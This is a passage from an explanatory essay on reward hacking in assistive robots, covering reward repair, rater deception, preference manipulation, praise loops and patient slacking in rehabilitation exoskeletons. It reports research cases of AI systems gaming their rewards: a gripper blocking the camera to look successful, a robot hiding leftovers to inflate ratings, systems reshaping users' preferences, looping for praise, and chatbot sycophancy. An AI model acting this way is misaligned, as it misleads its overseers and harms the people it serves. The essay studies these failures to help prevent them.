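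The diabetes task also shows that what counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of true reward. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient with little money. Their true reward was the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits, and their proxy was a medical measure of risk. Their larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true reward and used a proxy meant to keep costs down. Sacrificing money for health therefore counted as hacking in the first experiment, while the second counted the opposite trade-off. Both choices of true reward are defensible, but an actual patient might agree with neither.

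The usefulness of a penalty for leaving the reference policy depends on how good that policy is. On the traffic and diabetes tasks, the χ² penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. On the pandemic task, it closed only 11 per cent. The reference policy there was far from the best one, and the penalty discourages large departures from it.

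Suppose Anna's carers had rushed her at 97 per cent of meals and used each of the other three ways of feeding her at 1 per cent. Always feeding her at her own pace would then have a χ² of 99, the same as always giving her pudding. The penalty could no longer help the robot tell a large improvement from a disaster, and pudding would still have the higher estimated pleasure. The correlation between pleasure and welfare would also be only 0.02, so the proof would guarantee almost nothing.

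Weakening the penalty isn't a good solution either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that a strong penalty limits the robot to roughly what a poor reference policy achieves, while a weak one leaves it free to exploit the proxy. At any setting, the guarantee covers only policies made up of things the reference policy sometimes does, so it can't support improvements such as an exercise that a patient's therapists have never tried.

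### Correcting the reward with human judgements

If the reference policy is poor, the designer can try to correct the reward instead. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) describes an earlier method in which people judge whole episodes of behaviour. The software trains for a while on the designer's reward and then shows the user what it has learned. The user marks episodes that contain unwanted behaviour and explains which parts mattered. The software generates similar episodes from each marked one and uses them to train a model that predicts the user's feedback on episodes the user hasn't seen. The software then adds these predictions to the reward and resumes training. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied or a set number of rounds has passed.

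This method suits faults that a person can recognise by watching. A user could mark a dinner of only pudding and explain that the problem was the lack of other food. The method assumes that users know unwanted behaviour when they see it, but nobody can tell from a single dinner that Anna's arm is getting weaker.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for comparisons instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction, g:

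repaired reward = proxy + g

In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward and pairs recordings of its behaviour with recordings from a reference policy. A person picks the better recording in each pair, and the software updates g to fit these choices. The pairing helps because the trained policy's behaviour reveals errors in the reward, and the reference policy gives the person something different to compare it with.

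Like the exoskeleton studies, the method assumes that people are more likely to choose the better option when the difference is large. The probability that a person prefers record a to record b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

where R is the total reward that the current formula gives a record. Take one meal at Anna's own pace, which has a proxy reward of 6, and one pudding meal, which has 9. The proxy implies a probability of only 5 per cent that someone would prefer the ordinary meal. If a dietitian keeps choosing it, the correction has to change. A g of −8 for pudding would lower its reward to 1 and raise the predicted probability to 99 per cent.

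The software could fit the same answers by raising the reward for ordinary meals, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discourage this. When the person disagrees with the proxy, their training formula favours lowering the reward for the worse record over raising it for the better one. When the person agrees with the proxy, the formula keeps the correction close to zero. They chose this approach because many hackable rewards are too high for a few bad behaviours and roughly right elsewhere. Raising the reward for whatever the reference policy does would also lead the robot to copy that policy's faults.

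The tests of the repaired rewards used the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and a harder version of the tomato grid. After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every competing method on three of the tasks, and on traffic they matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. By the end, they matched or beat every competing method on all four tasks, and their policies outperformed the reference policies. They also matched or beat the competing methods when the reference policy was random.

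Two other methods failed on the tomato grid for different reasons. After about 1,800 comparisons, the method that started from scratch had learned that visiting tomatoes was good, but not that only the first visit to each one mattered, so its robot stayed next to a single tomato. The other method corrected the proxy but collected comparisons only from its own policies. Those policies went to the sprinkler and passed only a few tomatoes on the way, so the corrections did not cover tomatoes elsewhere on the grid.

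That second competitor is the closest any of this research comes to robots handling objects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that its developers, Cao and colleagues, got strong results with it on robotic manipulation tasks in 2025, but suspect that it worked there because the proxies already led the robots towards the goal. If so, it may help with a feeding robot that spills too much soup, but not with one that has learned to serve pudding because doing so raises user satisfaction.

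No people took part in the repair tests either. The software generated each preference from the true reward, with some random errors, so the simulated judges had access to the true reward, which is unavailable in practice. They also never tired, although each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for diabetes and 6,241 for the pandemic. The diabetes comparisons paired 39 records from each of the two policies, and each record covered almost a week of treatment. A doctor might save time by ranking the records instead of comparing every pair, but would still have to assess 78 records per round.

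Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and error-free judgements of a particular kind, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy, though it may still be much worse than the best policy. They describe a simple case where the robot finds something better than the reference policy, the person's answers agree with the current reward, and the corrections stop before the robot has tried the best option. In the diabetes simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again, so a reward that is safe for one amount of optimisation may not be safe for more.

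The repair also depends on who makes the comparisons. If Anna compares the meals just after eating, she may well say that she preferred the pudding. Her answer agrees with the proxy, so the software leaves the reward for pudding at 9. A dietitian who compares records from a month of each diet would give the opposite answer, and so might Anna if she saw those records.

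## Raising the score by influencing the user or hiding failures

Methods for repairing a reward assume that the person judging the robot knows what happened and that the robot's behaviour does not change her preferences. Either assumption can fail. The robot can change what she sees so that poor help looks good, or change what she wants until she is pleased by help she used to dislike. It can also exploit the way people give praise by earning the same praise repeatedly without finishing the job. A learning algorithm will settle on such behaviour if it brings in more reward, even without any intention to deceive.

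### A gripper in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned its reward from a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. This works well when a person can easily see whether the task has gone right. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, but the backflip it produced was much less elegant.

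Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object so that the robot only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

Here the robot's own actions made its performance look better than it was, and training reinforced the actions that fooled people best. A user who turns away from the camera when she is unhappy also makes the robot look better, but by accident.

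### Ratings based on a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their model, s is everything that happened and G(s) is its true total reward. The person sees only part of it, o, and forms a belief about what might have happened. Her judgement then reflects the average reward she expects:

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. The usual training method treats her judgement as if she had seen everything, so the robot learns to maximise G_obs instead of G.

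Suppose a robot gives Anna her lunch while her daughter is at work, and the daughter rates the robot each evening after looking at the plate. Anna finishes her lunch on 60 per cent of days and leaves half on the others. A finished lunch is worth 10 points and a half-eaten one is worth 4. If the robot scrapes the leftovers into the bin, a half-eaten lunch is worth only 2, because nobody knows to offer Anna something later. The daughter trusts the robot and believes that Anna finished her lunch in 90 per cent of the cases where the plate is empty. She therefore rates an empty plate at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and a plate with leftovers at 4.

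| What the robot does with leftovers | Average true reward | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them on the plate | 7.6 | 7.12 |
| Scrapes them into the bin | 6.8 | 9.2 |

The robot learns to scrape the plate. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the robot's behaviour makes the person overestimate the result by more than they would under the best policy, and the robot's score goes up. Anna's appetite may have nothing to do with the robot, but another of their examples shows that a robot can learn to hide bad results whether they come from chance or from its own poor work.

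Scepticism may not remove the robot's incentive to scrape the plate. If the daughter knew that the robot always scraped it, and how often Anna finished her lunch, she would rate an empty plate at 6.8. She gives leftovers a 4, so the robot would still score higher by scraping. The incentive disappears only if she believes that fewer than a quarter of empty plates mean Anna ate a full lunch. Lang and colleagues show that the daughter's ratings would be right on average if she reasoned perfectly and always knew which policy the robot was following, but they call this case unrealistic.

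Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose the robot can't open the bin's lid, but the daughter doesn't know this and believes that the robot has scraped half of the empty plates she sees. She rates an empty plate at 6, so a robot that serves lunch properly and leaves the plate alone averages only 5.2. The robot could instead stop after every mouthful to show the spoon to a camera, which spoils the meal and lowers its value by 2 points. The daughter can then see what Anna ate, so she rates these lunches correctly, and they average 5.6. The robot therefore learns to film every mouthful, and the average value of Anna's lunches falls from 7.6 to 5.6.

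Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The robot's behaviour makes the person underestimate it less, but lowers the true reward. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem is that these two failures cover every case in which the person's view depends only on what happened. Take a truly best policy that doesn't get the best ratings, and a policy with the best ratings that isn't truly best. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic:

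average rating = average true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-rated one raises the rating and lowers the true reward. The overestimate must therefore have grown or the underestimate must have shrunk, because they are the only other terms in the equation.

Even a user who is present the whole time can miss some of what the robot does. For example, a patient may not be able to tell how much of the lifting a rehabilitation machine did.

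### Allowing for what the person cannot see

Telling the training software what the person can see and what she believes sometimes fixes the problem, but Lang and colleagues show that it can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited data. In the lunch example, the software can learn from the daughter's ratings only that an empty plate is worth 9.2 on average. That average fits a full lunch worth 10 and a scraped plate worth 2, but it also fits a full lunch worth 9 and a scraped plate worth 11, because 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 11 is also 9.2. Under the second set of values, which the ratings can't rule out, the robot should hide leftovers whenever it can.

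Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on two small examples in which software installs programs and can hide error messages or produce needlessly long logs. They simulated the human judge and gave the training method the judge's exact beliefs. Across four settings, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the judge's partial view found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the reward was still ambiguous there. No one knows a real daughter's beliefs this precisely, but Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the reward.

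Giving the person a better view is often simpler, as it was with the white lines. Lang and colleagues also mention combining judgements that are easy to get but based on a partial view with ones that are harder to get but based on a full view. For example, the daughter could stay at home for one lunch a week. But if the robot can detect that she is there, it may learn to leave the plate alone only on those days. Anna's weight would be a better check, because it reflects all her lunches, including those nobody watches.

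### Changing what the user wants

A better view doesn't help if the robot changes what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this possibility by adding a cognitive state for the user to the Markov decision process. This state covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The robot's actions can change the cognitive state, so an action that is bad by the user's current standards can be good by her later ones.

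Suppose Anna at first prefers to feed herself, and the robot decides each month whether to wait while she tries or to serve her. After a month of being served, she comes to prefer it. After a month of feeding herself, she prefers that again. These are her made-up scores for each month:

| Anna's preference at the start of the month | Robot waits | Robot serves |
|---|---|---|
| To feed herself | 6 | 2 |
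| To be served | 3 | 8 |

If the robot always waits, it collects 12 × 6 = 72 points in a year. If it always serves, it collects 2 in the first month, while Anna still dislikes it, and 8 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 90. A robot that maximises her satisfaction over the year will therefore serve her from the start, lowering its score in the first month to make her easier to please afterwards.

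By December, Anna sincerely approves of being served. Her ratings contain no error, and she can see everything the robot does. But by the standards she had in January, a year of being served is worth 24 points and a year of feeding herself is worth 72. By her new standards, the year of being served is worth 96 and the year of feeding herself is worth 36. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by all the standards the user could come to have.

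Their example is a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. Three exposures are enough for the system to gain reward by changing him. They also prove, more generally, that a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause an irreversible change between two sets of preferences if the user can give a higher long-run average reward after the change than before it.

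Carroll and colleagues use the term "real-time reward" for this method of scoring each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. They point out that recommender systems trained on clicks use it implicitly. Robots that learn from their users' reactions as they happen, like the Tega tutors, do too.

### How far ahead the robot plans

In Anna's case, serving and waiting earn the same total over three months, and serving pulls ahead in the fourth. A robot that looked only two months ahead would wait. The same is true if the robot discounts the future instead of stopping at a fixed date. If γ is the discount factor for one month, always serving beats always waiting when

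2 + 8γ/(1 − γ) > 6/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be above two-thirds.

For a robot that makes 90 offers of food a day with a discount factor of 0.999 per offer, the monthly discount factor is only about 0.07, so the robot has no incentive to spend a month changing Anna's preferences. If a single day of being served were enough to change them, the relevant discount factor would be the daily one, about 0.91, and the robot would benefit from changing them. A designer therefore needs to know how quickly users' preferences change to tell whether a planning horizon is safe.

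Shortening the horizon also rules out kinds of influence that take many steps. Some researchers have concluded that short-sighted systems are safer, but others have found the opposite, and Carroll and colleagues explain why both can be right. Some kinds of influence raise the reward immediately but lower it later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less, and a system that plans only one step ahead can't take that loss of trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Similarly, an exercise robot that praises every effort extravagantly might get a smile each time until the user stopped believing it. A longer horizon would discourage such praise, but it would also give the robot more to gain from slowly changing the user's preferences.

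### Eight ways to score a changing user

Choosing different preferences may not solve the problem any better than changing the horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

Another user, Ben, would rather sit in his chair than practise walking. A month in the chair is worth 6 to him and a month of practice 2. After a month of practice he comes to enjoy walking, and each further month of it is worth 8. A month in the chair is then worth 3, and it makes him lose the taste for practice. Ben's numbers are the same as Anna's, but most people would want a robot to coax Ben out of his chair and would not want one to talk Anna out of feeding herself.

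The table shows what each approach recommends over a year, if waiting for Anna and leaving Ben in his chair count as doing nothing.

| Approach | Preferences that score each month | Recommendation for Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's preferences in that month | Change them |
| Final reward | The user's preferences at the end of the year | Change them |
| Initial reward | The user's preferences at the start | Do nothing |
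| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the user would have had without the robot | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's preferences in that month, but the robot may not alter how they develop | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's current preferences, looking one month ahead | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
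| ParetoUD | All the preferences the user could come to have, none of which may rate the robot as worse than doing nothing | Do nothing |

Anna's and Ben's numbers are the same, so any rule based only on those numbers must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The privileged reward avoids this problem only because the designer decides in advance whose new preferences are an improvement.

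The approaches under which the robot would do nothing here don't always prevent influence either. If Anna had already preferred being served when training began, a robot that used her initial preferences would go on serving her, and would push her back towards being served if she changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If a system encourages him because of his original ambition, he becomes a poet and hates it, so the system has influenced him away from the preferences it was serving.

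ParetoUD is the strictest of the eight. It allows influence only if every version of the user prefers the outcome to having no system, and it also requires a policy that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. The drawback is that doing nothing is often the only policy that qualifies. In that case, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers consider whether to build the system at all.

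That seems too strict for rehabilitation, where changing a patient's attitude to exercise is often part of the treatment. But a human therapist can discuss the aim with Ben beforehand, and he can agree to be pushed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the user can't directly express a preference about how his preferences should change. They acknowledge this limitation, which means the model leaves out what would mainly distinguish Ben's case from Anna's.

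### Going in circles for praise

A robot can also gain reward by repeating whatever earns praise, without hiding anything or changing anyone's mind. Suppose a robot fetches Anna's glasses and she thanks it. If thanks count as reward, the robot could put the glasses back out of reach and fetch them again. Even if she scolds it for taking them, each repetition still increases its total reward as long as the scolding counts for less than the thanks.

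Such loops are likely because people tend to give generous feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone examined feedback from 46 people who had trained software to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative feedback overall, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive feedback even though their programs could not clear ten lines in a game. Akalin and Loutfi report the same positive bias among people who teach social robots.

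If a loop earns an average of 0.5 points per step and γ is 0.99, its total value is

0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

Suppose the goal is 19 steps away and each step can earn at most 1 point. Going straight to the goal earns at most 19 points, and the rewards stop when the robot arrives, so the robot does better by going in circles. If γ is 1, circling forever earns an infinite total, which is more than any finite reward for finishing could add.

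Knox and Stone tested this with models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained the car. They used each model as the reward for a learning program and varied γ. All 19 programs ended up with the worst possible performance when γ was 1, and 18 did when it was 0.99. Yet every program collected more predicted human reward when γ was 1 than when it was 0. The researchers watched five of the failed programs, and all five were looping.

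Those people had trained a program that considered only immediate reward, so they never had to respond to a looping car. In a second experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a small grid while it learned from their feedback with one of five discount factors (γ). Success fell steadily as γ rose. At least one trainer tried to adapt and found that only punishment had much effect. Even so, for 35 of the 42 trainers, the rewards around at least one loop added up to a positive total.

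Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to loop, because the robot then considers only the reward for its next action. But the robot learns only which actions people approve of, not what those actions are for. If something blocks its usual route to the glasses, it can't work out another way to reach them.

In a later paper, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone made tasks continuous, so that reaching the goal restarted the task instead of ending the rewards. This reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, and robots could then learn from people while planning ahead. The problem came back when the software updated its estimates mostly for situations close to the current one, as it might have to in a more complex world.

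### Praise as communication

The loops arise because the software treats praise as something to accumulate, which may not be what people mean by it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train cartoon dogs to reach a house by a path without walking through the garden. Each person watched 24 dogs make one move apiece and responded to each on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats).

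The researchers then added up the responses along a loop that followed part of the path and returned through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20, so a dog that only wanted treats would have done well to keep repeating the loop. Most participants even agreed that a dog would prefer being scolded twice and praised four times to getting no response. They understood that the rewards could outweigh the punishments, but they don't seem to have designed their feedback with that in mind.

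In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to learn the route gradually and then walk the loop on the last day. The loop's total was still positive for 24 people, and the average was +0.67. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated this with 41 new people and a dog that walked the route perfectly for seven days before looping. The average fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. So people cut back on praise once a learner is reliable, although they still rewarded the individual correct steps. A robot that began looping on its second day might never become reliable enough for people to cut back.

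Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to tell the learner whether an action was right. A robot built on this assumption would start with a set of policies the teacher might have in mind and raise the probability of those that include the action she praised. Anna's thanks would then be evidence that she wants the robot to fetch her glasses when she needs them. The robot would gain nothing by repeating the loop, because it wouldn't be trying to collect thanks.

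People also seem to interpret punishment this way when they receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but does no harm to work as well as a harmful one.

This is a good answer to the loop problem when the user is deliberately teaching the robot. But even the people training cartoon dogs didn't all use rewards the same way. In the first experiment of the later paper, 15 people mostly rewarded correct moves, while another 16 rewarded any move that stayed on the path, including moves away from the house. Reading praise as communication also works only if the user is trying to communicate. When Anna smiles at a spoonful of pudding, she isn't telling the robot what to serve tomorrow. And if her daughter praises the robot for an empty plate, the praise is sincere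 but based on a false belief.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Some of these problems depend on when people give their ratings, so one possible remedy is to collect ratings after the consequences are known. If Anna's daughter rated the robot after a weekly weigh-in, scraping the plate would no longer look like success. Carroll and colleagues describe the general argument for waiting, which is that people's judgements tend to improve with time. For example, some exoskeleton wearers disliked the assistance at first but later came to value it.

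But waiting to collect feedback makes changes in preference harder to deal with. Suppose Anna rates each month at the end of it, instead of reacting during meals. In the first month of being served, her reactions at the table would add up to 2. By the end of the month she has come to like being served, so she gives the month 8, while she would have given a month of feeding herself 6. The robot therefore raises its score by changing her preference in the first month, whereas it needed four months with live reactions.

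So the delay that lets the daughter find out about the leftovers also gives the robot time to change Anna's standards. This is why Carroll and colleagues think final reward gives systems even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. Hindsight is most useful when the important consequences are facts the robot can't alter by persuasion, such as weight or arm strength. Keeping Anna's original ratings alongside the later ones would show that her view had changed, but someone would still have to ask her why.

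Hindsight also slows learning, because one weekly rating covers 630 offers of food and the software can't easily identify which offers influenced the rating.

### Evidence from chatbots and robots

Evidence from real systems comes mainly from chatbots, which developers train on people's comparisons of their answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this training to final reward because people choose after reading the answers, when an answer may already have flattered or persuaded them. They cite 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when the human judges had a partial view or little time.

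These results make the theory more credible, but they don't show how often a robot would behave this way. Because a chatbot acts through language, it has far more ways to please someone than a feeding arm, which has very few. A companion robot that speaks through a language model is closer to the chatbot.

There seems to be no documented case of an assistive robot in everyday use hiding its failures, changing its user's preferences to earn more reward, or repeating a loop of actions to earn praise. The gripper was simulated, the looping programs drove a simulated car or crossed a grid on a screen, and the work on changing preferences is theoretical. The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because few assistive robots that learn from reward have been in homes for long, and evaluating them by total reward, as is usual, would make any of these behaviours look like a success.

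## Help that suits the user now and weakens them later

Engineers have studied a similar problem in rehabilitation robots for about twenty years, and the evidence there is firmer. A robot that guides a weak arm or leg can make a movement accurate by doing the work itself, but the patient then misses some of the practice that recovery depends on. Researchers can estimate how much of the force comes from the robot and how much from the patient, and they can test the patient's unaided ability months later.

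The controllers in this research minimise movement error. They don't estimate how patients feel and aren't rewarded for satisfying them. A robot that learned from its user's comfort would probably err in the same direction, but that is an inference from the rehabilitation results.

### Why patients ease off

The earliest rehabilitation exoskeletons moved a patient's limb along a fixed path, regardless of what the patient did. Dalla Gasperina, Roveda and colleagues (2021), in *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*, explain that such passive movement is useful early on, when it can keep soft tissue from stiffening. But patients don't plan the movement themselves, so they can't learn from getting it wrong.

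Experienced therapists try to give the least help that lets the patient complete the movement. Many robot controllers imitate this by helping more when the movement goes off course. Suppose it takes 20 newtons to lift a patient's arm, and she and the robot supply 10 each. If she eases off to 8, the arm sags slightly, and the robot detects the error and supplies 12. The arm is back on course, so she has no reason to push harder, and the robot makes up the difference again the next time she eases off.

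Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls this slacking and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement error is small. Patients can slack without deciding to. People seem to balance accuracy against effort when they move, so when a robot keeps the movement accurate, they put in less effort.

### The robot has to let go first

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out how a robot could help without causing this. Their example is a person walking on a treadmill with an impairment that makes one leg step too high. On each step i, the leg reaches a height x(i), and the desired height is x_f. The robot chooses its next force, R, to minimise the cost

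J = ½(x(i+1) − x_f)² + ½λR(i+1)²

The first part penalises error and the second penalises the robot's own help. The constant λ sets how much the help counts.

The person is adapting too. If e is the error in step height and u is the force from the person's muscles, then

u(i+1) = f_H u(i) − g_H e(i)

The forgetting factor, f_H, is the share of the last step's force that the person keeps, and g_H is how strongly they correct for the last error. When the error is near zero, the force decays because there is almost nothing to correct. Earlier measurements on ten people gave an average f_H of 0.76, so after five nearly perfect steps about 25 per cent (0.76⁵) of the person's force would remain.

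The model treats the leg as a spring of stiffness K. The error therefore depends on the sum of three forces, from the muscles, the robot and the impairment (I):

e = (u + R + I) / K

An extra newton from the robot changes the step height by 1/K. Setting the derivative of J to zero then gives the robot's best force:

R(i+1) = −e(i+1) / (λK)

The robot can't know the next error in advance, so it predicts the error from the person's own update rule. Substituting the prediction gives a rule for the robot that closely matches the person's:

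R(i+1) = f_R R(i) − g_R K e(i) + c(f_H I(i) − I(i+1))

The last term allows for the impairment and helps to limit the error when the impairment first appears. The robot also has a forgetting factor:

f_R = f_H / (1 + λK²)

When λ is positive, the denominator is greater than 1, so f_R is smaller than f_H. A robot that minimises this cost therefore reduces its force faster than the person does. Emken and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and a measured stiffness of 3 newtons per centimetre, which makes f_R about 0.40. After five nearly perfect steps, 25 per cent of the person's force would remain but only 1 per cent of the robot's.

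If the designer instead set f_R at 0.90, the robot would keep 59 per cent of its force after the same five steps. Under the formula, a value above f_H would require a negative λ, which would reward the robot for pushing.

A simplified case shows why the partner that forgets more slowly ends up supplying more of the force. Suppose a small, steady error makes the person and the robot each add 1 newton per step, while each keeps only a fraction f, the forgetting factor, of its previous force. Each force then settles at 1/(1 − f) newtons. The person's force settles at 4.2 newtons, while the robot's settles at 1.7 newtons if its forgetting factor is 0.40 and 10 newtons if it is 0.90. In practice, the robot's larger force would also shrink the error, leaving the person with even less to correct.

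The penalty on help is essential. If λ were zero, the robot would cancel the entire predicted error on every step, leaving the person nothing to correct. Their force would fall to 25 per cent in five steps and 6 per cent in ten, but the walking would look perfect throughout because the robot would make up the difference.

### Healthy walkers with an artificial impairment

Emken and colleagues tested the controller on ten healthy people aged 23 to 39. A robot held one leg as they walked and created the impairment by pushing the leg upwards during each forward swing, with a peak force of about 6 per cent of body weight. It could also assist by cancelling part of its own push.

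Without assistance, the walkers at first stepped much too high, then gradually learned to press the leg down against the upward push. When the push stopped without warning, they kept compensating for it. The size of this after-effect shows how much a person has learned to do for themselves, which the accuracy of assisted steps can't show.

With assistance, the walkers' first errors were much smaller. The robot's help decreased as they learned but never reached zero, partly because the robot kept responding to the natural variation in people's steps as if it were error. The after-effects tended to be smaller than after unassisted practice, although this difference was not statistically significant.

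The researchers then made the robot largely ignore errors within three standard deviations of the walker's usual step height. The standard deviation averaged 1.3 centimetres, so the robot tolerated errors of about 4 centimetres in either direction. This tolerance allowed the assistance to fade to zero for all ten people, and their after-effects did not differ significantly from those after unassisted practice.

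Four of the ten participants also walked with a robot whose forgetting factor was 0.90. Once the forces had settled, the robot cancelled 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the impairment. In the last case, it pressed the leg down harder than the impairment pushed it up. The after-effects were significantly smaller than after practice with the full impairment, as the theory predicted.

The sample was only four people, and the researchers set the robot's value relative to an average. The standard deviation of f_H was 0.21, so an individual walker's f_H could easily have been above 0.90. This may be one reason the four results differed so much, though the experiment can't confirm it.

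Emken and colleagues also say their set-up is not rehabilitation. Healthy people learned to counter the push within tens of steps, whereas recovery from a stroke takes months and involves weakness, fatigue and damaged sensation. They call the controller optimal only in a technical sense, because they had to choose the cost function and λ by judgement. Even successful assistance can slow learning, since it exposes people to the difficulty gradually. Emken and colleagues suggest a robot might do better to amplify errors than to reduce them when large errors are safe and don't discourage the patient.

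### Effort and recovery after stroke

Patients reduce their effort when a robot can take over, at least over a few minutes. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) asked stroke patients to follow a moving target with their weak arm while a robotic exoskeleton helped. The robot adapted to each person's errors and reduced its force when the errors were small. The researchers analysed results from 13 patients.

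The patients normally supported about half the weight of their arm, and the robot supported the rest. In one condition, they also had to watch for certain symbols in the corners of the screen and click a mouse with the other hand. Their upward force then fell by about half, leaving the robot to carry roughly three-quarters of the arm's weight. The vertical tracking error doubled, so the robot didn't fully make up for the lost effort.

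Having the exoskeleton beep faster as the error grew largely solved the problem. The patients' effort and accuracy returned close to their usual levels, and they still clicked correctly about as often. The beeps also made patients work harder when there was nothing to distract them, but the tracking error did not change significantly, so a robot that measured only the error would not have detected the extra effort.

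The result could matter for robots that try to make exercise enjoyable, because a lively game might keep a patient happy while drawing attention from the arm to the screen. This is speculation, since the experiment's distraction was a dull clicking task, and other games might focus attention on the movement.

Secoli and colleagues measured effort during two-minute exercises, not recovery. There is less evidence that slacking harms recovery. Reinkensmeyer says he knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a machine that moves patients' legs on a treadmill, and did not actively address slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients remained passive.

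Both trials fit the theory, but his article is a personal account of the field, not a systematic search. The Lokomat result doesn't show that slacking was the cause either. Secoli and colleagues point out that the weaker results of robot-assisted walking practice could also come from the wrong kind of sensory stimulation or too little variation between steps.

A small study of arm training looked more directly at how assistance affects recovery. Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues (2013), in *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, describe a model that two of them fitted to data from nine people over ten training sessions. In the model, the amount of voluntary control a patient has on the next attempt depends on three things:

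- how much control they retain from the current attempt
- how much they learn from performing well
- how the robot's assistance affects them

The third effect was negative overall, which suggests slacking, but it was significant only in a few patients, the least impaired. Perhaps patients who could barely move had little effort to withdraw. How much control patients retained from one attempt to the next best predicted how well they did in the three months after training.

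Balasubramanian (2026), in *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, cites the same nine-person study as some support for the view that patients who slacked more recovered less. Casadio and colleagues' own account is more cautious, and is the better guide because it distinguishes slacking from poor retention. A patient may lose progress between attempts because the robot helped too much, or because the damaged brain retains less of what it learns.

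In 2013, Casadio and colleagues wrote that no clinical trial had directly tested the slacking hypothesis. They also cited a study in which patients who controlled a robot with their own muscle signals recovered more than patients whom the robot moved passively. This supports making patients take an active part, but because the study compared active training with fully passive movement, it doesn't show how much help is too much for someone who is already trying.

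### How assistance can speed recovery

A serious argument for giving more help is that a patient who can't complete a movement even once may see little point in trying it a hundred times. Reinkensmeyer argues that physical assistance reconnects the intention to move with an actual movement, which makes patients more motivated and confident.

Motivation matters because recovery takes a lot of practice. Reinkensmeyer describes the EXCITE trial, which showed that intensive training can substantially improve hand function after a stroke. Participants wore a mitt on their good hand for 90 per cent of their waking hours and trained for up to six hours a day. Reinkensmeyer doubts that many patients could keep up such a schedule, and sees robots as a way to get closer to it.

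Suppose a patient makes 100 unassisted movements in a session at 90 per cent of her full effort, then gives up. With a robot's help, she makes 300 movements at 60 per cent. If recovery depends on total effort, the assisted session is twice as useful even though she tries less on each movement, because it equals 180 full-effort movements and the unassisted one equals 90. The unassisted session would be better if recovery required an intensity she reached only without help, or if the robot's help reduced her effort to 20 per cent.

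Balasubramanian's causal model includes both effects. It's a diagram in which arrows show how one part of therapy influences another, and three of its routes start with assistance:

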